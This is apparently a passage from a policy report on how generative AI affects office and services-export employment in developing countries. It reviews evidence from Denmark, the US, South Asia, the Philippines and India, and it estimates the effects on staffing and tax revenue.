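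A guest commentary in AI Frontiers predicts that AI will cancel the low-wage advantage that lets poorer countries grow by exporting office work. These countries would also lose the training, since people who learn to run a payroll for a British client often go on to start companies or teach others. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warns of a similar outcome, which it calls "premature deprofessionalization". Most of the remaining work would be in farming and low-skilled services, which the Bank considers too little to support broad growth.

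The counterargument is that AI also removes barriers that kept many poor countries out of the market, and language is a large one. Blinder and Krueger thought American jobs were easier to offshore than German or French ones because India has many more speakers of English than of German or French, and Ozimek counted a shared language among the advantages of American freelancers. With good machine translation, a bookkeeper in Hanoi could work for a company in Osaka or Munich. AI can also draft contracts, explain foreign tax forms and write sales pitches, tasks that burden small firms most. By making trade cheaper in these ways, AI could let more countries export services, and a wider range of them.

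Both arguments can be right about different work. Translation widens the market only if clients still want a person once language is no longer an obstacle, and a model that can translate for a call-center agent can usually answer the customer itself. The pessimists have the better case on call handling and data entry. The argument that translation widens the market is stronger for work that a person must take responsibility for, such as engineering drawings or accounts that someone has to sign.

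Early figures are inconclusive. The World Bank's 2026 report shows employment in developing countries rising in the sectors most exposed to AI, but also finds that generative AI is changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms with foreign business. Kenya has put much of its effort into call centers, content moderation and data labeling, so its million jobs depend heavily on the work that AI is most likely to take over.

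## What AI has done to jobs so far

Economists began measuring AI's effects on jobs soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, much faster than they had counted the jobs that offshoring moved abroad. They use the release as a starting point and track employers month by month through payroll records and online job advertisements. By mid-2026 they had found no sign of mass layoffs, but they had found that employers in several countries were hiring fewer people, especially young people, for office work that AI does well. They disagree about how much of the drop AI caused.

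### Denmark's linked records

Denmark imports its frontier AI, its firms can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones, and its statistics office has monthly records of what employees earn. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should have an early effect, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The economists linked the answers to government records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

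They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't:

effect = (change in users' pay since November 2022) − (change in non-users' pay over the same period)

Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but pay records show that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT was released. Comparing changes in pay matters because a simple survey might have made this gap look like an effect of AI. Since the release, the two groups' pay and hours have moved together, closely enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Daily users did no better or worse, and neither did people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

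About 43% of workplaces encouraged workers to use chatbots, and their total hours and rates of hiring and dismissal changed no differently from those elsewhere.

The work itself changed more. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained staff to use them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot now spent time looking for AI-written homework. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, but people who have just changed jobs also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

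Several of the Danish occupations did lose young workers. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from roughly 8%. The fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, as it should have been if chatbots were responsible. Within the margin of error, the share could have fallen by an extra third of a point at those workplaces. Since they make up 43% of the total, chatbots could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

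That limit assumes that the other workplaces are a fair comparison. An employer that hasn't introduced chatbots may still stop recruiting juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, and this method would miss that. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that spillovers onto non-adopters were negligible, but they also name hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the decline. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had also used one at work, which made the difference between the two groups smaller.

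### Job advertisements in 84 economies

Few importing countries have records like Denmark's, but employers advertise jobs online almost everywhere. *Who Takes the Hit?*, a background paper by Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu for the World Bank's 2026 report, uses 555 million advertisements from 84 economies, posted between early 2021 and mid-2025. The paper ranks occupations by how easily AI could replace the worker, then compares advertisements for the more replaceable half with those for the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release. It adjusts for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which also rose sharply in 2022.

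In rich countries, job advertisements for occupations more replaceable by AI fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap grew over time, according to a summary published by AMRO (2026), an economic monitoring body for East and Southeast Asia. In middle- and low-income countries, the fall was much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu) used a similar method on 285 million US advertisements and found a 12% fall.

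The average for poorer countries may be a poor guide to any one of them. Among countries with similar incomes, the fall was larger where people used more AI, had more schooling, spoke better English and sold more digital services abroad. India and the Philippines have at least two of these traits, so their risk is probably closer to that of a rich country than the average suggests. China also fits the pattern. The World Bank reports that a study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found losses in entry-level, well-paid and high-education jobs, mainly in the larger and richer cities.

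Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of jobs. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. AI also makes advertisements so easy to write that some employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling, which would hide a fall in hiring. Informal employers rarely advertise online, so the data cover only part of the labor market in poorer countries. Advertisements also don't record dismissals.

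### South Asia's two numbers

The World Bank reports that job postings in South Asia fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release and that monthly listings for some white-collar occupations there fell by about 20%. These figures look hard to reconcile.

The 1.6% figure comes from a sample of about 196,000 firms. It is the fall in South Asian recruitment associated with moving from fairly low AI exposure (the 25th percentile) to fairly high exposure (the 75th), not the total fall. The 20% figure covers only the occupations that AI can most readily take over and, according to the South Asian Herald, is relative to other fields. Upper-middle-skilled and entry-level workers lost the most. Both figures can be right because few South Asian workers hold jobs that AI can readily take over. According to the World Bank, AI exposes only 7% of the region's jobs to automation without also making the workers more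 productive, compared with 15% in other emerging markets.

Local branches of foreign multinationals cut their job advertising more than purely local firms did. The World Bank attributes this to multinationals being able to move automated tasks easily to another country, while many local firms have yet to adopt AI. A government that watches only domestic firms would therefore notice the change late.

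AI-related jobs grew from 2.9% to 6.5% of South Asian listings between January 2023 and March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, and jobs requiring AI skills paid nearly 30% more than other white-collar work. Most of these jobs require advanced technical education, so they are little help to a commerce graduate who can't find a first job in accounts. In a February presentation, the World Bank (2026) described the regional pattern as higher productivity for experienced workers and less hiring at entry level.

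Some of the 20% may have little to do with AI. Technology companies in many countries were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and they recruit for many of the same occupations.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most recent evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

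Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The picture was very different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in 2022, there are now 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the rest:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

so young employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

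The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Fewer workers of every age have been leaving their jobs since 2022, and departures among the young fell at least as much in highly exposed work as in the least exposed. In California, however, another group of researchers found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not consistently in occupations where they mostly use it to improve their own work. This difference is the best reason in the study to suspect AI, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect the two kinds of occupation differently.

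AI may not explain the whole gap between the most and least exposed groups, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled for other reasons, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18% to 9%. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of its real effect, so the two figures are better read as the ends of a range.

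Occupations exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in them rose about 13 percentage points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. That fall erased the pandemic gain and continued for about another 17 points, leaving relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 levels.

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. It shows a gap of 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024, while the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households, shows a gap of 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

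The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell. The Danish data are much better evidence on causes because only they record which employers had adopted chatbots, but they stop in December 2024. The American gap has kept widening since then, long after interest rates peaked, and the effects of a rate shock or the end of a pandemic boom should have faded by now. AI probably accounts for some of the recent widening, but nobody has yet shown how much.

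### From faster tasks to fewer workers

AI has made people faster at particular tasks. In studies listed by the World Bank, it cut the time people took by 40% for simple writing and 56% for a programming task. Microsoft's Copilot assistant cut the time that knowledge workers at 66 large firms spent on email by 12%. The largest gain on the World Bank's list, 88% for software engineers, comes from a survey that asked them how productive they felt.

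Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 15%. Their study is the closest to the work that importing countries sell. The company introduced the assistant in stages, and the economists compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. The study is wrongly listed as a randomized trial in the World Bank's table. Its design is good, but the company could have chosen to start with teams that were improving anyway.

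Experiments of this kind usually find that novices gain the most, yet employers are hiring fewer of them. One explanation is that the assistant supplies what a novice would otherwise spend months learning, so a team can handle the same calls with fewer trainees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest another explanation. AI is good at knowledge that people can write down, such as accounting rules, which is most of what a new graduate brings. It is worse at what people learn from years of dealing with customers, so it makes experienced staff more valuable. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, but the link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for education.

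Gains for whole firms are much smaller than for single tasks. AI adoption raised output per worker by about 4% between 2019 and 2024, according to a study of 12,000 European firms cited by the World Bank. A clerk who writes letters 40% faster may spend only an hour a day on them, and the Danish survey suggests that most of the saved time goes to other duties.

The Kenyan AI adviser for small businesses helped owners who were already doing well but lowered the performance of those who were struggling. Stronger owners questioned it until they got advice that fitted their shop, while weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit them. A government that gives every small business a chatbot without training the owners to use it could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak businesses.

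### When a study finds no effect

Many studies of AI and jobs in importing countries will detect no effect, as the 84-economy study did for poorer economies. A ministry has to work out whether AI had no effect or the study couldn't have detected one.

Low adoption is the simplest explanation when a study finds that AI has had no effect on jobs. If a tenth of employers use AI to automate work and those employers cut hiring by 20%, national hiring falls by 2%, which most labor force surveys can't distinguish from noise. Such a finding mostly reflects how few employers have adopted AI, and is little evidence of what happens to workers when a firm does.

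Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Take a country with 100,000 office clerks, of whom 20% leave each year to retire, change careers or raise children. Employers normally hire 20,000 replacements. Suppose they hire only 10,000:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who leave | 20,000 | 18,000 | 16,400 |
| Clerks hired | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
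| Clerks at the end of the year | 90,000 | 82,000 | 75,600 |

Almost a quarter of the jobs disappear in three years without any redundancies. If people under 26 usually fill 40% of the vacancies, 12,000 of them miss out on a job. Jobs disappear faster where more people leave each year. A call center that loses 40% of its agents each year and stops recruiting will have 36% of them left after two years.

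Layoffs and hiring freezes call for different responses. Laid-off workers have a former employer, a last payslip and often a claim to severance pay or unemployment insurance, so a government can find them. People who were never hired don't appear in any company's records, and many haven't paid into unemployment insurance long enough to claim it. They may also have found other work. In the American payroll data, growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the fall in more exposed ones, leaving total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds only about 2% lower. Employment totals don't show how many of these people took work below their qualifications.

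National totals can hide this completely. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is therefore

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.6%

of all employment at most, against overall growth of 6%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a cross-country paper from the Isaac Centre for Public Policy in India, concludes that national unemployment rates cannot detect the short-run effects of AI at all.

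A null result is more informative when its margin of error is small. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects above 2%, which is a useful limit, though 2% of the hours worked by a million office workers still equals 20,000 jobs. The American Community Survey comparison allows for anything from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so it can't settle the question. A ministry that commissions a study should ask for the margin of error before the headline result.

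Most countries that collect social security contributions can track hiring better with those records than with a household survey, because employers have to register each new worker. A statistics office can count new registrations each quarter by age and occupation, and compare occupations exposed to AI with the rest. The series should start in 2018, so that the pandemic boom isn't mistaken for a normal year. Where the records don't include occupations, the industry and starting wage are a rough substitute. If registrations of workers under 26 fall in exposed work while departures hold steady, that indicates a hiring freeze. If departures rise as well, employers have probably started dismissing people.

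A finding of no effect applies only to the period studied. The Danish records end in December 2024, the South Asian listings in March 2025 and the 84-economy data in mid-2025. Workers in those years mostly used chatbots that answered questions and drafted text, and employers had little chance to try agents that can process an insurance claim from start to finish. Of these data sets, only the American payroll data run into 2026.

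## Protecting jobs that depend on services exports

Studies of AI and hiring mostly examine how employers use the technology. In services exports, the foreign client decides whether to replace workers with AI, so jobs may be lost even if the employer has not adopted it. Philippine law governs how a call center in Cebu treats its agents, but nobody in the Philippines takes part in an American phone company's decision to have a voice model handle its billing questions.

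Clients may use AI as a reason to pay less for the same work, or they may buy more because the service has become much cheaper. To predict how employment will change, a ministry has to track how much work clients send and how much each worker completes.

### The staffing test

The two quantities combine in a short formula:

change in staff = (1 + growth in volume) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

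To keep everyone employed, the volume of work, such as calls answered or invoices processed, has to grow at least as fast as output per worker. If an AI assistant raises output per worker by 15%, as it did for the customer-support agents in the American study, and clients send 10% more work, the number of staff falls by 4.3% (1.10 ÷ 1.15 − 1). If clients send 20% more, it rises by 4.3%.

Exporters usually publish revenue, not volume, and falling prices drive the two apart. To recover volume, divide revenue growth by the price change:

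growth in volume = (1 + growth in revenue) ÷ (1 + change in price) − 1

A company whose revenue rises 2% while its prices fall 4% is doing about 6% more work. If output per worker rose by 15%, it would need about 8% fewer people, even though its annual report would show revenue growth.

### The Philippines: more revenue, fewer new jobs

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times article by University of the Philippines economist JC Punongbayan. Contact centers and related support work added roughly 60,000 workers that year, so AI has not yet shrunk the sector.

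Revenue is growing faster than employment, though. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that contact-center revenue rose from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion in 2025, while staff rose from 1.62 to 1.68 million. Revenue per worker therefore rose by about 3%, from $19,600 to $20,200. American prices rose by almost as much, so inflation alone could account for most of this increase. But if AI is lowering the prices contact centers charge, the average worker is handling more work than the revenue suggests. Only a count of calls and cases would show how much more work each worker is handling, if any.

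The industry's own forecast is weaker than its recent results. In July 2026 its trade association, IBPAP, replaced its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million, according to Ammachchi (2026) in *The Philippine Paradox*. Punongbayan sees the change partly as a correction of an unrealistic plan, since the old target needed annual growth of 9.6% and the industry grew 3.7% in 2025. That is a reasonable explanation for the top of the range, which needs about 4%, but not for the bottom, which is below today's employment. If the volume of work grows 5% a year, the top of the range implies that output per worker will rise about 1% a year, and the bottom about 6%.

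Sources disagree about the size of the sector, mostly because they count different things. The 1.68 million figure covers contact centers and business process management, about 89% of the total. The 1.89 million figure, often rounded to 1.9, adds the rest of the industry, such as software. The World Bank's figure of 1.3 million is close to the industry's own count for 2020, so it may be out of date. The growth rates differ because Ammachchi's 4.4% for 2025 was a forecast, while 3.7% is the reported result. A ministry should use one series consistently, because switching from the World Bank's figure to IBPAP's would look like a gain of about 600,000 jobs.

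These totals exclude workers who have a job but no work. Philippine law lets an employer suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, which is known as "floating status". Former employees of the outsourcing company TTEC allege that it put at least 1,500 agents on floating status after Verizon ended a contract. Ammachchi doesn't link that contract to AI, and the complaint is a matter for the labor department. But companies in the Philippines rarely announce layoffs, so a loss of foreign clients may first appear as more workers on floating status. Unions want a law, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, that would close what they call a loophole.

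### India: from hours to results

Indian IT companies used to charge clients for the hours their engineers worked, so an engineer who finished faster earned the company less. Clients now want to pay for results. About 80% of the contracts in one segment of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which covers finance, human resources and other business services, tie payment to outcomes, its chief executive told Reuters (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*). The share has doubled since late 2023, according to a person with knowledge of the matter. HCLTech agreed to run cloud services for the German utility E.ON without payment for the first year, after which its fee depends on efficiency gains.

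When clients pay for results, an exporter keeps the benefit of AI making its staff faster, at least until the clients ask for a discount. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized company, said clients were already demanding the same work for 25% to 30% less. To earn as much per worker after a 25% price cut, a company needs each worker to produce 33% more (1 ÷ 0.75), and after a 30% cut, 43% more. Few tools raise output that much across a whole business, so companies must accept thinner margins, use cheaper staff or turn down the contract. Infosys has rejected some contracts. Tech Mahindra's chief executive complained that rivals were promising productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years.

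The effect on total revenue is much smaller so far, because most contracts have not been repriced and companies are winning new work. The investment bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce Indian IT revenue by 3–4% in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Nomura thinks the pressure could ease within two or three quarters.

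Employment reports from October 2026 seem to contradict one another. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) counted all staff at the five largest companies between April and September. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) used data from the staffing company Xpheno to report a 3% fall in headcount at major tech companies in 2026, but counted only IT and engineering staff.

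Job counts depend as much on the period covered as on the firms included. Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26* reports that the whole industry gained 140,000 workers in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, while the top five firms lost nearly 7,000. EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) shows how a good quarter at one firm can make a flat year look better.

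| Source | Who it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | All staff, five largest companies | April–September 2026 | +16,055 |
| Visit in Rajasthan | All staff, five largest companies | April 2025–March 2026 | nearly −7,000 |
| Visit in Rajasthan | Whole industry | Fiscal year 2026 | +140,000, to 5.9 million |
| EconoTimes | Infosys | July–September 2026 | +4,480 |
| EconoTimes | Infosys | Year to September 2026 | +551 |
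| Mathrubhumi | IT and engineering staff, major companies | 2026 | −3% |

The five largest companies added 3,097 people in the first half of the last fiscal year but ended the year with nearly 7,000 fewer than they started with, so they lost about 10,000 in the second half. They have since gained 16,055, which means their headcount rose by about 6,000 over the year to September 2026. They employ more than a million people, so employment is roughly flat. Revenue at most of them grew 1–3% in the April–June quarter. With prices falling 4%, output per worker is probably rising by about 5% or 6% a year. The true figure may be lower, because several of the companies are using more subcontractors, who aren't included in the headcount.

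The reports also disagree about who is losing out. Former Infosys finance chief V. Balakrishnan told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone", meaning the practice of hiring large numbers of junior engineers under a few managers. Yet new graduates made up 60–65% of the net growth at the five largest companies, and this fiscal year Infosys expects to hire 20,000 of them and TCS about 25,000. Recruiters describe losses among people with five to twelve years' experience in manual testing, software maintenance and basic technical support. A plausible reason is that companies can more easily give clients a 25% discount by staffing projects with graduates who use coding agents than with testers who have had ten years of raises.

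This is the reverse of the American payroll results, in which young workers lost ground and older ones didn't. This pattern may not last, and a government that copied American advice and protected only new entrants would overlook workers such as a 32-year-old tester in Pune with a mortgage. Job advertisements can also mislead here, because the large companies recruit many graduates directly from colleges. Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026) found that nearly 60% of 57,000 openings were for mid-senior or senior staff, but such counts can miss those graduates.

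### Freelancers without an employer

Bangladesh has one of the world's largest groups of online freelancers, who design logos, enter data and write code for foreign clients. They face the same risk as call-center agents, with less protection. When a client starts using an image model and stops posting jobs, nobody is dismissed, so there is no notice, severance pay or labor complaint. The sharp fall in outsourced jobs on the platform the World Bank cites shows how fast such work can shrink. It does not measure how much freelancers' incomes fell, because some will have moved to other platforms or kept regular clients who no longer advertise.

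Employment surveys miss much of the work freelancers lose, because someone whose hours fall from fifty a week to ten still counts as employed. Bank records are a better source. Most foreign payments to freelancers arrive through banks or licensed payment companies, so a central bank could publish the number of people who receive them each month and the median amount. If the number of recipients holds steady while the median falls, freelancers are competing for less work. Some freelancers keep their earnings in accounts abroad, so the figures will be too low, but the trend is still useful.

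### American measures against offshoring

Exporters also face a political threat that doesn't depend on what AI can do. American politicians want call-center jobs back and have proposed several ways to make foreign services more expensive or less attractive. As of early December 2026, none of the measures below was in force.

Two senators from different parties introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025, but it has not advanced beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would apply to employers that move a call center abroad or contract out at least 30% of their call volume overseas, according to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. These employers would have to give the labor department 120 days' notice and would go on a public list that generally bars them from federal grants and guaranteed loans. For a company that receives no federal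 money, the main penalty would be damage to its reputation.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, internet and cable companies, voted in March 2026 to ask for comments on possible rules of its own. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (FCC, 2026) raises the possibility of limiting the share of calls that a company can send abroad, making agents disclose where they are, and letting customers ask for an agent in the United States. The FCC had not adopted a final rule by November. The rules would cover only communications companies, though *Press 1 for America*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the FCC is considering whether some could apply to other businesses that call consumers.

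A cap on the share of calls a company can send abroad could quickly reduce a foreign call center's work. If a phone company sent 60% of its calls to a center with 2,000 agents and the FCC set the limit at 30%, half of those calls would have to go elsewhere, and about 1,000 agents would lose their work.

Two proposed US tax changes would reach further. The *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, would impose a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025) reports that its sponsor, Senator Bernie Moreno, failed to pass it by unanimous consent. It went to the Finance Committee in October 2025. congress.wiki's *To amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986 to deny deduction* summarizes a House bill from February 2026 that would stop companies from deducting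 such payments from their taxable profits. With corporate tax at 21%, losing the deduction would cost a client $21 for every $100 it spends in Manila, compared with $25 under the HIRE Act.

Any of these bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even so, Punongbayan suggests that uncertainty may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect.

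A ministry needs to know whether trade barriers or AI are eliminating jobs, because lobbying in Washington can help only with the first and training only with the second. It can ask exporters how many staff serve each type of client and compare the changes. Suppose that in the year after an FCC rule, staff who serve American phone companies fall by 12%, staff for other American clients fall by 4%, and staff for Australian clients rise by 1%. The rule probably explains most of the 8-point gap between the first two groups, because it covers only phone companies and similar firms. The 5-point gap between other American clients and Australian clients could come from faster AI adoption in the United States, or from American clients who fear that the rules will spread.

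Rules meant to bring call center jobs back to the United States may also speed up automation. A phone company that can't send its calls to Cebu can hire Americans at several times the wage or let AI answer, and the Philippines would lose the work either way.

### What an exporting country can do

Punongbayan recommends moving to more specialized work, namely complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated processes. This work requires judgment and knowledge of a client's business, and clients entrust it to people with a record of handling sensitive data well. Omega Healthcare, which serves the American market, was planning to increase its Philippine staff from 2,500 to 5,000 in 2026.

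But it would take a hundred expansions of that size to employ 250,000 people, about 15% of the contact-center workforce. Many call-center agents would need a long course or a nursing license to move into these jobs. In India, jobs in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity are growing by about 16% a year while overall IT hiring falls by 3%. The recruitment company TeamLease Digital warns that people who lose older jobs may lack the skills for the new ones. Frontier models are also improving at financial analysis, so a five-year plan built on one specialty is risky.

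**Services exporters can sell AI deployment and oversight.** Clients need people to connect a model to their systems, test it and handle the cases it gets wrong. TCS is placing more engineers in clients' offices to do this. The work pays well and uses what exporters already know about how their clients operate.

Deploying and supervising AI for foreign clients employs few people. In a call center where 1,000 agents each handle 1,000 calls a month, automating 60% of the calls would leave work for 400 agents. Checking one automated call in twenty would take another 15 people, each doing 2,000 checks a month. Call volume would have to grow 2.4 times before all 1,000 people had work again. Frontier model providers could also sell deployment themselves, which would put exporters in competition with their own suppliers.

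Exporters that depend on American clients can look for others in Japan, Germany, Australia or the Gulf, and machine translation makes this easier. Company size also matters less than it used to. Mid-sized Indian companies have taken contracts from larger rivals by moving quickly and pricing flexibly. In the April–June quarter, Persistent grew by 16% and Coforge by about a third, compared with 1–3% at four of the largest companies. Firms in Nairobi or Hanoi could try the same approach.

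The numbers are daunting for an established exporter. Suppose American clients provide 70% of its work and cut it by 10%, while AI raises output per worker by 15%. To keep all its staff, the company would need 73% more work from everyone else:

(1.15 − 0.70 × 0.90) ÷ 0.30 = 1.73

New markets can soften a decline and protect against American rules, but they are unlikely to replace the American market within a few years. Clients in the new markets can also buy the same AI.

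New call center agents traditionally learn on simple calls, which are the first that AI takes over, so beginners need another way in. Punongbayan proposes paid apprenticeships that lead to harder work under supervision, since an industry that hires only experienced people will run out of them. India's large companies are still hiring graduates without being required to, which suggests that employers see some value in training beginners.

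Clients who pay for results won't pay extra for a beginner, and an employer that trains one may lose that person to a competitor. A government can share the cost of training, but some of the money will go to hires that employers would have made anyway. If it pays $1,500 for each of 10,000 apprentices, and 7,000 of them would have been hired without the subsidy, it spends $15 million to create 3,000 additional apprenticeships, or $5,000 for each one. The government can reduce this waste by paying only for hires above the employer's average over the previous three years, and by holding back part of the subsidy until the apprentice has moved into a regular job.

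For the Philippines, apprenticeships and specialized work are the better options because they are useful whether call-center jobs are lost to AI or to American rules. Selling oversight is worth supporting for the revenue, but not as a way to reemploy call-center staff.

### Warning signs

Contracts change earlier than headcount, since a company can lose a client months before it lays anyone off. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients are revisiting IT contracts before their renewal dates because AI reduces the time and people the work requires. *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (Business Standard, 2026) describes another sign, which is that a few large contracts keep total contract value up while small projects become scarce.

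A labor ministry can collect most of the following each quarter from the twenty or thirty largest exporters and promise to publish only totals.

| Sign | Where to find it | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| More clients reopen contracts early | Exporter survey | Price cuts will arrive before renewal dates |
| Fewer small contracts, steady total value | Company reports | New work is drying up behind a few big deals |
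| Volume grows more slowly than output per worker | Exporter survey | Staff numbers will fall |
| More workers stay on the books without pay | Social security contributions | Layoffs that nobody has announced |
| Staff with 5–12 years' experience leave and nobody replaces them | Social security records | AI is taking over routine technical work |
| Work for American clients falls while other work grows | Exporter survey | American rules, or faster adoption there |
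| Freelancers' median foreign income falls | Central bank | Less online work to go around |

Some of these signs will be false alarms. TCS has so far replaced the revenue it lost to lower prices with new work, and clients that reopen contracts sometimes sign larger ones. The third sign deserves the most attention, because if output per worker grows faster than the volume of work for four quarters in a row, an exporter can avoid cutting staff only by letting margins fall.

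## Estimating the effect on national income and tax revenue

When AI displaces workers at exporters or local firms, national income and tax revenue can also fall. A finance ministry can estimate both losses by tracing where the money that paid those workers' wages goes instead.

### Following a replaced wage

Suppose a firm replaces 100 workers who each earn $6,000 a year. Their wages came to $600,000, on which the government collected $120,000 in income tax at 20%. The firm now pays $200,000 for a foreign AI contract and $100,000 to local staff who supervise it, saving $300,000. The supervisors pay $20,000 in income tax. If the firm keeps the saving as profit and pays 25% tax on it, the government collects another $75,000, for a total of $95,000. If competition forces the firm to pass half the saving on to its customers, the total falls to $57,500.

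| | Before | Firm keeps the saving | Half goes to lower prices | Foreign client automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $120,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Tax on profit | 0 | $75,000 | $37,500 | 0 |
| Total tax | $120,000 | $95,000 | $57,500 | 0 |
| Income left in the country | $600,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 0 |

The last column shows a case where the 100 workers served a client abroad that now buys the model directly. The client keeps the whole saving, and the $120,000 disappears.

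When a local firm automates, the loss can be reduced if customers spend what they save or displaced workers find other jobs. Customers who save $150,000 will spend some of it, and a 10% sales tax would recover up to about $14,000. If the firm keeps the saving, displaced workers would need to earn $125,000 in new wages, taxed at 20%, to restore the lost revenue, and $200,000 to restore the country's income.

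That recovery depends on whether the government can tax the new jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy that imports AI and has a large informal sector, where workers pay no income tax. In the model, cheaper AI expands formal employment if it complements formal workers. If it replaces them, demand for formal workers falls and more people move into informal work. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, more than two-thirds of workers are already informal. A payroll clerk there who is laid off and starts selling food on the street may earn back some of the lost income, but the government recovers none of the income tax.

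With half the saving going to lower prices, each lost job in the table costs the government $625 a year. In the example country with 50 million workers, losing 16,000 to 520,000 jobs would therefore reduce annual tax revenue by roughly $10 million to $325 million. The upper figure is about 0.5% of the income tax the government would collect if every worker earned $6,000 and paid 20%. Each lost export job costs the government $1,200 in tax. It also reduces national income by $6,000, compared with $2,000 for a local job, so losing 100,000 export jobs reduces national income as much as losing 300,000 local jobs. These estimates leave out unemployment benefits and any new work people find.

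### When local services buy foreign agents

Calculations for a single firm leave out the fall in displaced workers' spending at other local businesses and the country's need to earn the foreign currency that pays for the AI. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models both effects.

The model divides the economy into a tradable sector that sells at world prices, local services such as accounting, and work that only people can do, such as care. Firms in the first two sectors use foreign AI agents for tasks whenever the agents cost less than workers. Displaced workers move to other jobs, which pushes pay down until it reaches the reservation wage, the lowest pay people will accept. After that, further automation reduces paid hours.

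The price of an agent depends on how well the supplier bargains:

price = s × (cost of a person doing the task) + (1 − s) × (supplier's own cost)

The supplier's share of the saving is s. If a person would cost $100 to do the work and the supplier's cost is $10, the buyer pays $23.50 when s is 0.15 and $69.40 when s is 0.66.

The country must then pay for the agents with exports, since the model rules out borrowing abroad:

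domestic income = tradable output × (1 − a) ÷ (T + N × b)

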